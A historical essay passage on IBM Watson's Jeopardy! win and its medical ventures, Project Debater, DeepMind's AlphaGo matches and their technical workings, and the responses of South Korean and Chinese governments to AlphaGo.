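The category title would have ruled out Toronto for most people. But Ferrucci told New York Times reporter Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*, that answers in "U.S. Cities" categories had included countries, European cities and mayors, so Watson gave the title little weight. The second half of the clue, "its second largest, for a World War II battle", also omits the words "airport" and "named", which a text search would need.

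The mistake cost Watson only $947. Players bet before they see the final clue, and Watson based its bet partly on how well it had done in categories with similar titles. It ended the first game with $35,734, while Rutter had $10,400 and Jennings $4,800.

### The result and the buzzer

IBM recorded the match in January 2011 at its own laboratory, in front of its executives and major clients. IBM was less certain of winning than the organisers of most later matches. Watson had won 39 of 55 practice games against former champions the previous autumn, and Jennings and Rutter were stronger than those opponents. IBM and the producers had agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound or needed spoken instructions. Watson won the two-game match with $77,147, more than three times as much as either opponent.

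Critics doubted that the score measured language ability, because Watson was quick on the buzzer. Players can't buzz until a light comes on after the host finishes reading, and those who press too early are locked out for a fraction of a second. Jennings and Rutter tried to anticipate the light. Watson received an electronic signal instead and could press the buzzer in about 10 milliseconds when its confidence was high. It buzzed in first on 24 of the 30 clues in one round.

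IBM maintained that the arrangement was fair, as IEEE Spectrum reported, and Rutter pointed out that he had beaten Watson to the buzzer a couple of times. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued on his blog that the contestants should have taken turns. He thought Watson would still have done very well, but the match would have been closer.

IBM's own estimates support him. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that Watson would beat two players of Jennings's class to the buzzer about 70% of the time when all three tried to answer. Three equally quick players would each have buzzed in first on a third of those clues, so speed roughly doubled Watson's share. But speed would have helped little without accurate answers, and in 2010 Watson was already right about 85% of the time on the 70% of clues it was most confident about.

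### What researchers made of it

Markoff described the result as a vindication for AI research, which had become a laughing stock in Silicon Valley after several well-funded companies failed in the 1980s. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field at Stanford, asked who would have thought it possible twenty years earlier. Stephen Wolfram, who had released an answering program of his own in 2009, didn't think Watson was really answering questions. He argued that much human knowledge isn't written down in words, so a program can't learn it from text. Communications of the ACM reported a debate over whether Watson was a new idea or only solid engineering. Ferrucci and colleagues had partly settled this, writing that how they combined more than 100 techniques mattered far more than any one of them.

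The effect on research funding is harder to establish, and much of the public money came before the show. A US government programme had helped pay for IBM's earlier system, and government tests had given researchers a common way to compare results. Several of Watson's strategies came from the work of Boris Katz at MIT, who started building a question-answering program in the early 1980s. *The Brains Behind Watson* (Hardesty, 2011) explains that this approach later gave way to search engines, which were less precise but much easier to build.

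The project brought question-answering researchers together through a workshop IBM hosted in early 2008 and a joint initiative with Carnegie Mellon University to help them reuse each other's work. This happened three years before the broadcast, so it resulted from IBM's investment rather than the television audience. None of these researchers said that the win had brought the field new grants.

### From the studio to the hospital

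IBM had chosen medicine as a market before the match. In June 2010 John Kelly, the head of IBM Research, told Thompson that he wanted "a Watson M.D." that could take in every new medical paper and answer questions in an emergency. He said the first systems might cost several million dollars. IBM planned to announce a physician's assistant program with Columbia University and the University of Maryland the day after the final broadcast. It hoped to have the program ready in as little as 18 months.

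Watson's sales had been slow when IBM created a separate business group for it in January 2014 and announced a $1 billion investment, including a $100 million venture fund (Marketplace, *IBM's Watson, for a billion*, 2014). An NPR report carried by WUKY (2014) cited a transcript, obtained by the Wall Street Journal, that put Watson's revenue over the previous three years at only $100 million, a tenth of the planned investment.

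The best-documented failure was at MD Anderson Cancer Center, part of the University of Texas. In 2012 it began working with IBM on the Oncology Expert Advisor, a system meant to read the records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients, suggest treatments and match patients with clinical trials. In early 2017 the university published an audit of the project, which had spent $62.1 million. Doctors never used the system in practice, and MD Anderson hadn't updated it to work with the center's new patient records, according to OPEN MINDS's *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*. The auditors found that the project had bypassed the normal approval process for information technology and that MD Anderson had awarded most of the contracts with IBM and the accounting firm PwC without competition.

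In 2022 IBM sold its health data and software business to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm. Press reports put the price at about $1 billion, while IBM had spent roughly $4 billion building the business. Much of that went to buying companies that held medical records and images, such as Merge Healthcare and Truven. By then IBM had also given the Watson name to products that had little in common with the quiz program, including weather forecasts and satellite image analysis. IBM says about 70% of the world's financial institutions use Watson, but one can infer very little from that figure about the technology that won on television.

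### Did the show set Watson up to fail?

One explanation is that the broadcast led people to expect too much. The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?* says viewers remembered that "AI is magic" and mostly forgot Watson's Toronto mistake. *Jeopardy!* also suited Watson better than a hospital would. Almost every clue has one agreed answer that somebody has already written down, and the team had thousands of old clues to train on. Watson could also stay silent when it was unsure. A doctor choosing a treatment may have no agreed answer to check against, and needs the most help when a program is least sure.

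IBM knew before the broadcast that adapting Watson even to another kind of factual question took new components and retraining on a new set of questions with known answers. In 2008 its researchers tried Watson's software on the factual questions from the government tests, which used simpler language than *Jeopardy!*, and it got about 35% right. After they added components built for those tests and retrained it on similar questions, it got more than 60%.

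The other explanation is that Watson failed commercially because of poor data and bad management. The MD Anderson case supports this, since a system that can't read the hospital's current records is useless however well it answers questions. After the audit, the university's spokeswoman told Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project* that the university was still looking for partners to apply "cognitive computing" to cancer, and that IBM could be one of them. However, the auditors were reviewing how MD Anderson bought the system, so their findings can't show whether Watson's medical advice would have been any good.

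Problems with data and management explain more of Watson's failure than the show does. IBM had planned to sell Watson to hospitals before the show aired, and the lack of suitable training data would have held it back even without the show. The show probably made the failure more expensive, because it gave IBM a famous name to sell. IBM probably would not have put $1 billion into an unknown product with Watson's sales. Watson's fame may also have made it easier for MD Anderson to sign contracts without considering competitors, though the audit covers only that one customer.

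### Project Debater

IBM's last public challenge of this kind was Project Debater, a program that debated people. A team at IBM's Haifa laboratory started work on it in 2012. The program searched a large collection of newspaper and journal articles for claims and evidence on a topic, arranged them into a four-minute speech, then listened to its opponent and composed a reply. IBM showed it to the press in San Francisco in June 2018. In February 2019 it debated Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, on whether governments should subsidise preschools.

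A debate has no score, so IBM decided the winner by having the audience vote before and after. Project Debater argued for subsidies, and its opponent, Natarajan, won because support for them fell from 79% to 62% while opposition rose from 13% to 30%. But 58% of the audience said Project Debater had done more to improve their knowledge of the subject, and 20% said Natarajan had.

In return, IBM got some press coverage, a paper in *Nature* in 2021 and several language-analysis features that it added to its Watson products in 2020. It didn't set up a business group around the program, and it doesn't appear to have reported any sales from it.

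## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016, and DeepMind's place inside Google

### From Atari to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to work towards *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. They wanted one method that could learn many tasks and chose to develop it on games, whereas IBM had built a new machine for each contest and then looked for a product to sell. Hassabis had been the world's second-highest rated chess player under 14. As a teenager he helped create the amusement park simulation game *Theme Park*, and he later took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience.

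The founders began with simple Atari video games from the 1970s. Their program needed months to win a single point at the table tennis game *Pong*, but it eventually won 21–0, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (2026). In 2013 DeepMind published results on seven Atari games. The program was told only to get a higher score, according to a profile of Hassabis by the private bank LGT. The method, *deep reinforcement learning*, applies reinforcement learning to a neural network with many layers. It was not specific to *Pong*, whereas Deep Blue's chess chip could only play chess.

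Google bought DeepMind in early 2014, its largest European acquisition up to then. Business Insider's *Google's British AI startup beat Facebook in the race* gives the price as £400 million. TianPan.co (2026), a blog reviewing a new biography of Hassabis, gives $650 million, about the same sum at the exchange rate of the time. The purchase came soon after the Atari results, which may have helped to bring it about. But DeepMind already had well-known backers, including Elon Musk, and LGT attributes its appeal to investors to Hassabis's own talents. Either way, DeepMind secured its most important funding before it played any public matches.

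Hassabis has often made the case for games. In an interview for *Architects of Intelligence*, he called them "just our training domain". He told Fast Company that a game is a small version of something important in life that one can practise many times. Few real problems allow that. A doctor, for example, can't treat the same patient a million times to see which drug works best, and Hassabis concedes that the real world is much harder than a game. Success at games is therefore good evidence that a learning method works on problems where it can practise many times and success is easy to measure.

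### How AlphaGo chose its moves

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, had discussed Go with Hassabis when both were students at Cambridge. In 2008 MoGo, a program Silver had helped write, became the first to beat a professional, though with a handicap of extra stones. MoGo and its successors used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which judges a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counting how often each side wins. By 2015 the best of these programs played like strong amateurs.

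The first sign that neural networks could do better came in December 2014. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) described a 12-layer network, trained on professional games, that predicted the expert's move in 55% of positions. Without looking ahead, it played as well as a leading search program that simulated two million positions per move. Ilya Sutskever, one of the paper's four authors, was then at Google Brain, Google's other AI group, and co-founded OpenAI a year later.

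In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe how AlphaGo extended this work. They first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server. It matched the human move 57% of the time, while the best result from any other group was 44.4%. They also trained a much cruder network that matched the human move only 24% of the time but chose in two millionths of a second, about 1,500 times faster.

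DeepMind then trained a copy of the policy network through self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, because training against only the latest version could have taught it tricks that worked only on that opponent. It received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

The value network, which predicts the winner from a position, was harder to train. When the team trained it on whole human games, it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network could recognise the game instead of evaluating the position. Its error was 0.37 on new games and 0.19 on the games it had trained on. The team then had the self-play network play 30 million games and trained the value network on a single position from each. The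 two errors became nearly equal, at 0.234 on new games and 0.226 on the training games.

During a game, tree search joined these parts. AlphaGo ran many simulations from the current position, and at each step it followed the move with the highest total of

average value so far + *c* × *P* × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

The average value runs from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). *P* is the probability that the policy network assigned to the move, and *c* is a constant that controls how widely the program explores. The second term is a bonus that starts high for moves a human would be likely to play and shrinks as the search visits them. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo evaluated it with the value network and also had the fast network play the game out to the end. It gave the two results equal weight and used them to update the average value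 of every move that led there. After the simulations, it played the move it had visited most.

The search worked better with the original policy network than with the self-play copy, even though the copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans consider a wider range of promising moves, while the self-play copy concentrated on one. AlphaGo therefore used a network trained on human games to suggest moves and one trained on self-play games to judge positions. Running on one machine, it won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. The version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, yet it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

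### The secret match and Facebook's announcement

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui between 5 and 9 October 2015, and DeepMind kept the result secret for more than three months. Tanguy Chouard, an editor at the journal *Nature*, watched the match. DeepMind submitted its paper to *Nature* on 11 November, and the journal published it at the end of January. Journals generally want results kept unannounced until publication, which may be enough to explain the delay. Secrecy also protected DeepMind, because few people would have heard if AlphaGo had lost.

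Meanwhile, Facebook was working on Go in public. In November 2015 its researchers Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu described a program, also based on a network trained on human games, that had reached the lowest amateur master rank. Kierulf (2015), a Go software developer, wrote *Go at Facebook* almost seven weeks after the Fan Hui match. He knew these details about Facebook's program, but his only information about Google's was a hint from Hassabis that a surprise was coming.

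On the morning of 27 January 2016, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that scientists had spent 20 years trying to teach computers to win at Go and were "getting close". He said that Facebook's program had taken six months to build and could choose a move in a tenth of a second (the British Go Association reproduces his post in *Mark Zuckerberg (of Facebook natch) posts about Go*). DeepMind's paper came out the same day. *No Go*, a Guardian column by HAL 90210 (2016), treated the post as a failed attempt to draw attention away from DeepMind and pointed out that Facebook's program had come third in a contest between machines. Business Insider reported that Facebook might have heard about the announcement and rushed out an update to its paper, which contained typos.

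The Business Insider report is hedged and names no source, though the timing looks suspicious. The competition was less even than the headlines suggested. Facebook had one researcher dedicated to Go, according to Fortune (2016), while DeepMind's paper had 20 authors. Facebook can't have hurried DeepMind into playing Fan Hui, because that match came before Facebook's first paper. The rivalry probably affected when Facebook publicised its work and how the press told the story, but had little effect on the research.

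### Why DeepMind challenged Lee

AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui left doubt about whether it could beat Lee, since Fan held only the second of the nine professional ranks and Lee held the ninth. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reports that two experts on game programs, Jonathan Schaeffer and David Fotland, still expected Lee to win. So did Ke Jie, the top Chinese player. Yoo Chang-hyuk, the coach of the Korean national team, said that Lee would win easily if AlphaGo played as it had in October, but that nobody knew how much it had improved since.

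DeepMind could measure the improvement in Elo ratings, which express playing strength as a number. The ratings it published in 2017 are 3,144 for the version that beat Fan and 3,739 for the version that played Lee. A gap of 595 points means the newer version would win about 97% of games between them. The tests didn't include Lee, so they couldn't establish with certainty how AlphaGo would do against him. DeepMind reportedly put AlphaGo's chances at 50:50, a figure that appears in a question its press team expected journalists to ask. Hassabis wrote afterwards that the 4–1 score had surprised DeepMind too.

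A defeat would have done DeepMind little harm, since most experts predicted one and the company could have tried again with a stronger program. A win over Lee would impress people who had never heard of Fan Hui. The accounts of the match don't identify who made the decision. Lee (2024) says the invitation came from Google. In *8 years later* (2024), he recalls that until the public announcement he thought the match was a casual experiment that he would win easily.

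The terms were simpler than those of the Deep Blue match. Google DeepMind (2016) offered $1 million to the winner and promised to donate it to UNICEF, science education and Go charities if AlphaGo won. Each player had two hours, followed by three one-minute countdown periods. All five games would be played at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, with live coverage on YouTube and on television in South Korea, China and Japan. But like IBM in 1997, DeepMind was both organiser and opponent, and its press team prepared to be asked whether it had set the rules to favour AlphaGo.

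A harder question on the list for DeepMind was whether Google would win whatever the result, because the match would strengthen its lead in AI. On 8 March Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told hundreds of journalists in Seoul that the winner would be humanity, "no matter who wins", according to the American Go E-Journal's *Humanity the winner at Deep Mind Challenge Match, Google Chief Says* (2016). Google's co-founder Sergey Brin also travelled to Seoul.

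### Move 37 and move 78

AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March, playing more aggressively than it had against Fan. Chouard, who had gone to Seoul for the match, quoted Lee in *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* as telling reporters, "I'm in shock."

In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move was a *shoulder hit* on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Players usually press an opponent's stones that are on the third line. Pressing from the fifth lets the opponent build secure territory along the fourth, which seemed too generous. Lee was smoking on a balcony when AlphaGo played the move. Some people in the room wondered whether Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who placed AlphaGo's stones, had put it in the wrong place.

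DeepMind's data put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo took its suggestions from a network trained on human games, but its search formula could still lead it to try such an unlikely move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* is 1 and AlphaGo has run 250,000 simulations, 200,000 of them through an obvious move with an average value of 0.04. The policy network gave that move a probability of 40%, but its many visits have reduced its bonus to 0.4 × 500 / 200,001, or about 0.001, for a total of 0.041. An untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 0.0001 × 500, or 0.05, so the search tries it next. If the value network and the fast playout rate the resulting position highly, the search keeps returning to it. Training on human games therefore made the search slower to try such a move, but what AlphaGo had learned from self-play could still lead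 it to choose the move.

Hassabis says that the stone AlphaGo played at move 37 of the second game was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later and was pivotal. Lee said the move convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* report describes an even game in which the commentators were unsure who was ahead until Lee resigned, more than ten points behind. The move was certainly original and strong, but the claim that it decided the game comes mainly from the winning side's later account.

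AlphaGo clinched the match by winning the third game. In the fourth, Lee played an unexpected move 78, which Google reported that month also had a probability of 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo then made a mistake at move 79 and lost. The formula partly explains why. Before Lee played the move, it lay deeper in AlphaGo's search tree, in a position the search would have reached far less often. With 100 visits instead of 250,000, the bonus for an untried 1 in 10,000 move falls from 0.05 to 0.001, so AlphaGo would hardly have searched it. But once Lee had played the move, AlphaGo could search from the new position, so its mistake at move 79 suggests that it also misjudged that position. AlphaGo won the fifth game on 15 March.

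### What Google gained

Estimates of the audience vary widely. In 2026 Hassabis wrote that over 200 million people had watched. Just after the match, he had written that tens of millions had watched live streams in China, and that a hashtag about it had received 200 million page views on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Page views count repeat visits and people who never saw a game, so the later claim may come from a misreading of the earlier one. A 2016 article republished by RealKM gives 60 million viewers in China. The English-language stream peaked at 99,896 viewers in the first game. Even the lower figures are very large for a board game, and the prize cost Google only $1 million.

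Google used AlphaGo's fame to introduce its chips. On 18 May its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running neural networks that the company had kept secret, and said it had powered AlphaGo against Lee. TechCentral.ie's *Google I/O* (2016) reports his claim that it did ten times as much work per watt as any processor on the market. The match can't have led to the chip, because the project had started several years earlier. *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* (Jouppi, 2016) gives that date and says more than 100 Google teams were already using machine learning. A year later, Google was offering TPUs through its cloud service.

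On 23 March, eight days after the last game, Google announced an early test version of a new machine-learning service for its cloud customers. SiliconANGLE's *New machine learning service could be Google's key cloud weapon* (2016) described it as a way to compete for cloud business. Work on the service must have begun before the match, so the match can only have helped to sell it, and there are no sales figures to show whether it did. Schmidt also linked AI to Alphabet's business while in Seoul. He said that AI would eventually be part of everything the company did, and he called the threat to jobs a natural next step (Meyer, *Google's Schmidt Sees AI Evolution As 'Natural' Despite Job Displacement*, 2016).

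DeepMind also benefited from being part of Google. The version of AlphaGo that played Lee ran on 48 TPUs, which no laboratory outside Google could have obtained. The match gave Google a public reason to keep funding a research group that had few products, and it made DeepMind known far beyond the field. It also led to government announcements in South Korea and a match against Ke Jie in China.

### From AlphaGo to protein folding

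DeepMind next set out to train a Go program without human games. In October 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program started from random play and knew only the rules. It used a single network to suggest moves and predict the winner, and unlike AlphaGo, it did not play games out to the end to judge a position.

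AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. At each turn it ran 1,600 simulations, which usually found a better move than the network alone. It then trained the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

where *z* is the game's result, *v* is the result the network predicted, *π* is the probability the search gave each move and *p* is the probability the network gave it. (The full formula also penalises very large numbers inside the network.) If the network gave a move 10% and the search gave it 80%, training pushed the network towards 80%. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network a better example to learn from.

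After three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. It ran on 4 TPUs, and the older version ran on 48. A network of the same design trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played Go less well.

The ratings suggest that dropping human games accounted for only a small part of the improvement behind AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score against the version that played Lee. An intermediate version, AlphaGo Master, used almost the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero but still relied on human data. It beat leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, and its rating of 4,858 was 1,119 points above that of the version that played Lee. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached 5,185, only 327 points more. Most of the gain therefore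 came from better methods and a better network while human data was still in use. Dropping the data mattered mainly because it let the method work where no human experts existed.

AlphaZero, announced that December, applied the same approach to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It learned chess within hours and played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions in the time Stockfish examined 70 million. The Ringer reported that grandmasters, who had long used computers to prepare, were more curious than threatened.

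DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, in 2018. AlphaFold 2 followed in 2020, and DeepMind released predicted structures for 200 million proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Hassabis has said that he knew the technology was ready for science the moment AlphaGo won in Seoul, and that protein folding came next. At a reunion with Lee in April 2026, he linked move 37 to the protein work, according to The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026).

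The technical connection between AlphaGo and AlphaFold is weaker than this suggests. AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already worked out in laboratories, and it had no opponent. Hassabis calls AlphaGo's most direct descendant AlphaProof, which combines language models with AlphaZero's learning and search to prove mathematical statements. Mathematics resembles a game in that a computer can check whether a proof is correct, so the program can practise without human help.

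In January 2016, six weeks before the match in Seoul, Hassabis already hoped to apply AlphaGo's methods to climate modelling and "complex disease analysis", as he wrote in a post quoted by History of Information. The match may still have affected when DeepMind turned to proteins, by giving the laboratory confidence and freeing people who had worked on Go. DeepMind also continued to work on games, moving on to StarCraft II.

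### When did the modern era begin?

For the tenth anniversary, Hassabis dated the modern era of AI from the Seoul match. He was more cautious in interviews, telling Fast Company that "maybe, looking back on it now", it was the beginning. In June 2026 he said "maybe" again at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). The week he spoke at the April reunion, he also met South Korea's president, signed an agreement with its science ministry and reportedly met the heads of LG and Hyundai.

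Many people in the field would date the start of the AI boom to 2012 rather than 2016. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton showed that a deep neural network could sort photographs into categories far more accurately than earlier methods. AlphaGo's design supports the earlier date, since Silver and colleagues cite the 2012 paper and gave their network the Go board as a 19 × 19 image. Zuckerberg also credited Facebook's computer vision team with part of the company's Go program. Google had bought DeepMind, and Musk and Altman had founded OpenAI, before Lee played his first game in Seoul. The match made a boom in research and investment that was already under way visible to the public.

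In June 2017, researchers at Google Brain published a paper introducing the *transformer*, a type of neural network in which each word of a text can draw on every other word. ChatGPT and its rivals grew out of it. Fast Company mentions the paper alongside the Seoul match as another sign of the new era, but the transformer took nothing obvious from the work on Go. Success at board games also didn't help people foresee what language models would do. In 2018, for example, Zachary Mason, a novelist and computer scientist, told The Ringer that AlphaZero's kind of AI wouldn't go much further, and that tasks involving language would stay human for the foreseeable future.

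The case for AlphaGo's technical influence on modern AI has grown stronger since then. Hassabis says that an advanced version of Google's Gemini model used an approach inspired by AlphaGo to reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and that the latest Gemini models also use some of its techniques. If so, today's systems combine the transformer, a kind of network introduced in 2017, with ideas about search and practice that AlphaGo made famous. The match would then be one of several sources of modern AI, which is a smaller role than Hassabis claimed in March but close to what he described in his more careful interviews.

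The most detailed independent history is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking with Hassabis (Council on Foreign Relations, *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*), so the book can't be fully independent of him on questions of motive. According to TianPan.co, AlphaGo is one of several subjects with chapters in the book, along with Atari, a scandal over patient data from Britain's National Health Service, AlphaFold, and the shock that ChatGPT gave the company. After that shock, in 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, where the transformer had come from, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab.

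## How South Korea and China responded to AlphaGo

### South Korea's trillion won

Within days of AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, the South Korean government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won (about $840 million) on AI over five years. The science ministry wanted a new research institute near Seoul to be the "pivot" of the country's AI research, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. Companies would set up the institute, and the government would then pay for its main research projects. Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea* lists the six companies that agreed to join: Samsung, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor, the telephone companies SKT and KT, and the web portal Naver. Each planned to invest about 3 billion won, for a total of about 18 billion, less than 2% of the government's figure.

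The match clearly affected the announcement. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes the ministry's strategy for the AI industry as a response to soaring public attention. The government also promised a second strategy later in 2016, on how AI would affect society and the economy. But the ministry had probably started work before the match, because persuading six of the country's largest companies to pay for a joint institute takes more than a few days.

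It is harder to tell how much of the trillion won was new. On 15 March, the day of the last game, ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* reported that the government's yearly funding for AI-related research was due to rise from 13 billion won to 20 billion. Five years at that level would total 100 billion won, a tenth of the announced sum. Either about nine-tenths of the fund was new, or the ministry was also counting money it would have spent anyway on neighbouring fields, such as robotics and software. Governments often do this when they want a large total, but only a breakdown of the trillion won could show which explanation is right.

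The institute seems to have ended up much smaller than planned. BounceWatch's *인공지능연구원 (AIRI)*, an entry in a company database, describes a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which was founded in 2016 and has 14 employees working on financial services and conversational characters. The name and year fit the government's plan, though nothing in the entry connects the two. If this is the same institute, it did not become central to Korean AI research.

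Korean academics interviewed for the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* in 2017 were sceptical. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, said investing in AI had become "a popular government catchphrase" only after the Go match. He worried more about the supply of software engineers than about funding. He said their number had been falling for over ten years and the recent recovery had come "a little bit too late". Kim Yeoung-hwan, a professor of computing at the science university KAIST, saw a gap between the real technology and the media's coverage of it. He said little had changed in Korea, although the government and businesses had at least started to see that AI was important.

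South Korea's government eventually tried to train more people through a 2.2 trillion won programme, which included six AI graduate schools and a target of 5,000 specialists, according to OpenGov Asia. In March 2019 the ministry chose the first three universities, which would share 9 billion won over five years, Jun (2019) reported in The Korea Times. That was three years after the match, and the shortage of engineers was much older, so AlphaGo was only part of the reason for the effort.

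In September 2026 the same ministry's proposed AI budget for the following year was about 9.4 trillion won (Financial News, 2026), 47 times the 2016 fund's yearly average. The government's reason this time was the powerful models that foreign companies kept releasing.

### The match at Wuzhen

Google held AlphaGo's next public match in May 2017 at the Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China, near Shanghai. The company had withdrawn from the Chinese market in 2010 over censorship and hacking, and the government still blocked its services. Ke Jie lost all three games and said afterwards that some of AlphaGo's moves "would never happen in a human to human match". Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes in *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) that some observers saw the summit as a charm offensive by a company hoping to return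 to China.

Official Chinese media covered the summit at length, but censors told websites that the match "may not be broadcast live in any form and without exception". Kania suggests that Google itself was the sensitive subject. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggests that the government wanted to protect national pride, since Go is a Chinese invention.

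Google's involvement alone can't explain the 2017 ban, because Chinese audiences had watched the Seoul match live in 2016, when the government was already blocking Google. By 2017, the likely loser was Chinese and Google was hosting the event in China. Either change could have led to the ban.

Some Chinese players took Ke Jie's defeat calmly. Jianlun Qian, who taught Go to preschool children in Wuzhen, had feared for the game after Lee Sedol lost. After Ke lost, Qian said he was indifferent to the results and was thinking about how AI could help teachers like him, according to MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*.

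### Chinese companies' own contests

Two weeks after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, Fortune's *This Chinese AI Team Is Taking on Google's AlphaGo* (2016) carried a Reuters report that a Chinese team would challenge the program. According to Kania, the team apparently never did.

In March 2017, Fine Art, a program built by Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, won the UEC Cup, a contest between Go programs in Tokyo. In January 2018 it beat Ke Jie despite giving him a two-stone handicap. DeepMind had published its method in *Nature* in January 2016, so a company with enough engineers and compute could follow it. Tencent showed that it could catch up quickly, but it had not invented the method.

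In January 2017 Xiaodu, a robot built by China's largest search company, Baidu, appeared on *The Brain*, a television show about mental feats, and narrowly beat the memory champion Wang Feng at recognising faces. Like IBM with *Jeopardy!*, Baidu used a popular programme to advertise an ability it could sell. Both companies' first wins came before the match in Wuzhen and before the government published its national plan for AI.

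### The plan of July 2017

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. It set targets for *gross output*, which counts an industry's sales to other industries as well as to final customers. Ding translated the targets as follows.

| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | AI-related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) | 1 trillion yuan |
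| 2025 | World-leading in some fields | 400 billion yuan ($60.3 billion) | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan ($150.8 billion) | 10 trillion yuan |

The core industry roughly means technology that many businesses can use, such as computer vision and AI chips, while the related industries make products such as smart vehicles and robots. Ding warns that the line between them is fuzzy. A Chinese market research firm expected the core industry to produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the first target required tenfold growth in three years. These industrial goals were very ambitious, but none required China to build AGI.

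### Was AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment"?

In a 2017 New York Times report by Paul Mozur, two professors who had advised on the Chinese plan called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment". The phrase means a rival's success that frightens a country into action, as when the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 led the United States to spend heavily on science and space. According to Ding's summary, the professors said that the victory over Lee Sedol had made officials immediately reconsider their AI strategy.

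Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist who once ran Google's Chinese business, did the most to popularise the idea, in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). In a passage republished by Asia Society, he describes looking out of his office window at Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, during the Ke Jie match. He writes that people there found AlphaGo's victories "both a challenge and an inspiration".

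The professors' account deserves more weight than Lee's, because they had worked on the plan while he was describing the mood among entrepreneurs. But AI professors and AI investors both benefit when a government thinks AI is urgent. Meng (2023), in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, drew on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in two Chinese cities, and found that international capital and the Chinese state had come to talk about AI in similar ways. This may help explain why an investor and two government advisers gave the same account.

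One can test the story by comparing the dates of the match and the government's decisions. Most of the dates below come from *Battlefield Singularity* (Ding and Kania, 2017).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan, covers robotics and intelligent manufacturing |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three ministries issue a five-year plan for robotics |
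| May 2016 | Four agencies issue a three-year plan for AI |
| July 2016 | The government names 15 scientific "megaprojects", none devoted to AI |
| October 2016 | The Obama administration publishes the first of three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | AI becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council issues the national AI plan |

Chinese planning for AI began before AlphaGo. Four agencies would probably have needed more than the two months after the match to agree on the plan of May 2016. Baidu's chief executive, Li Yanhong, had been calling for a national "China Brain" project since 2015, and *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?* (February 2017) describes it as already approved. City governments were also acting on their own, and Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan. Carnegie Endowment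 (2025) adds that the plan built on a large existing system of state venture capital.

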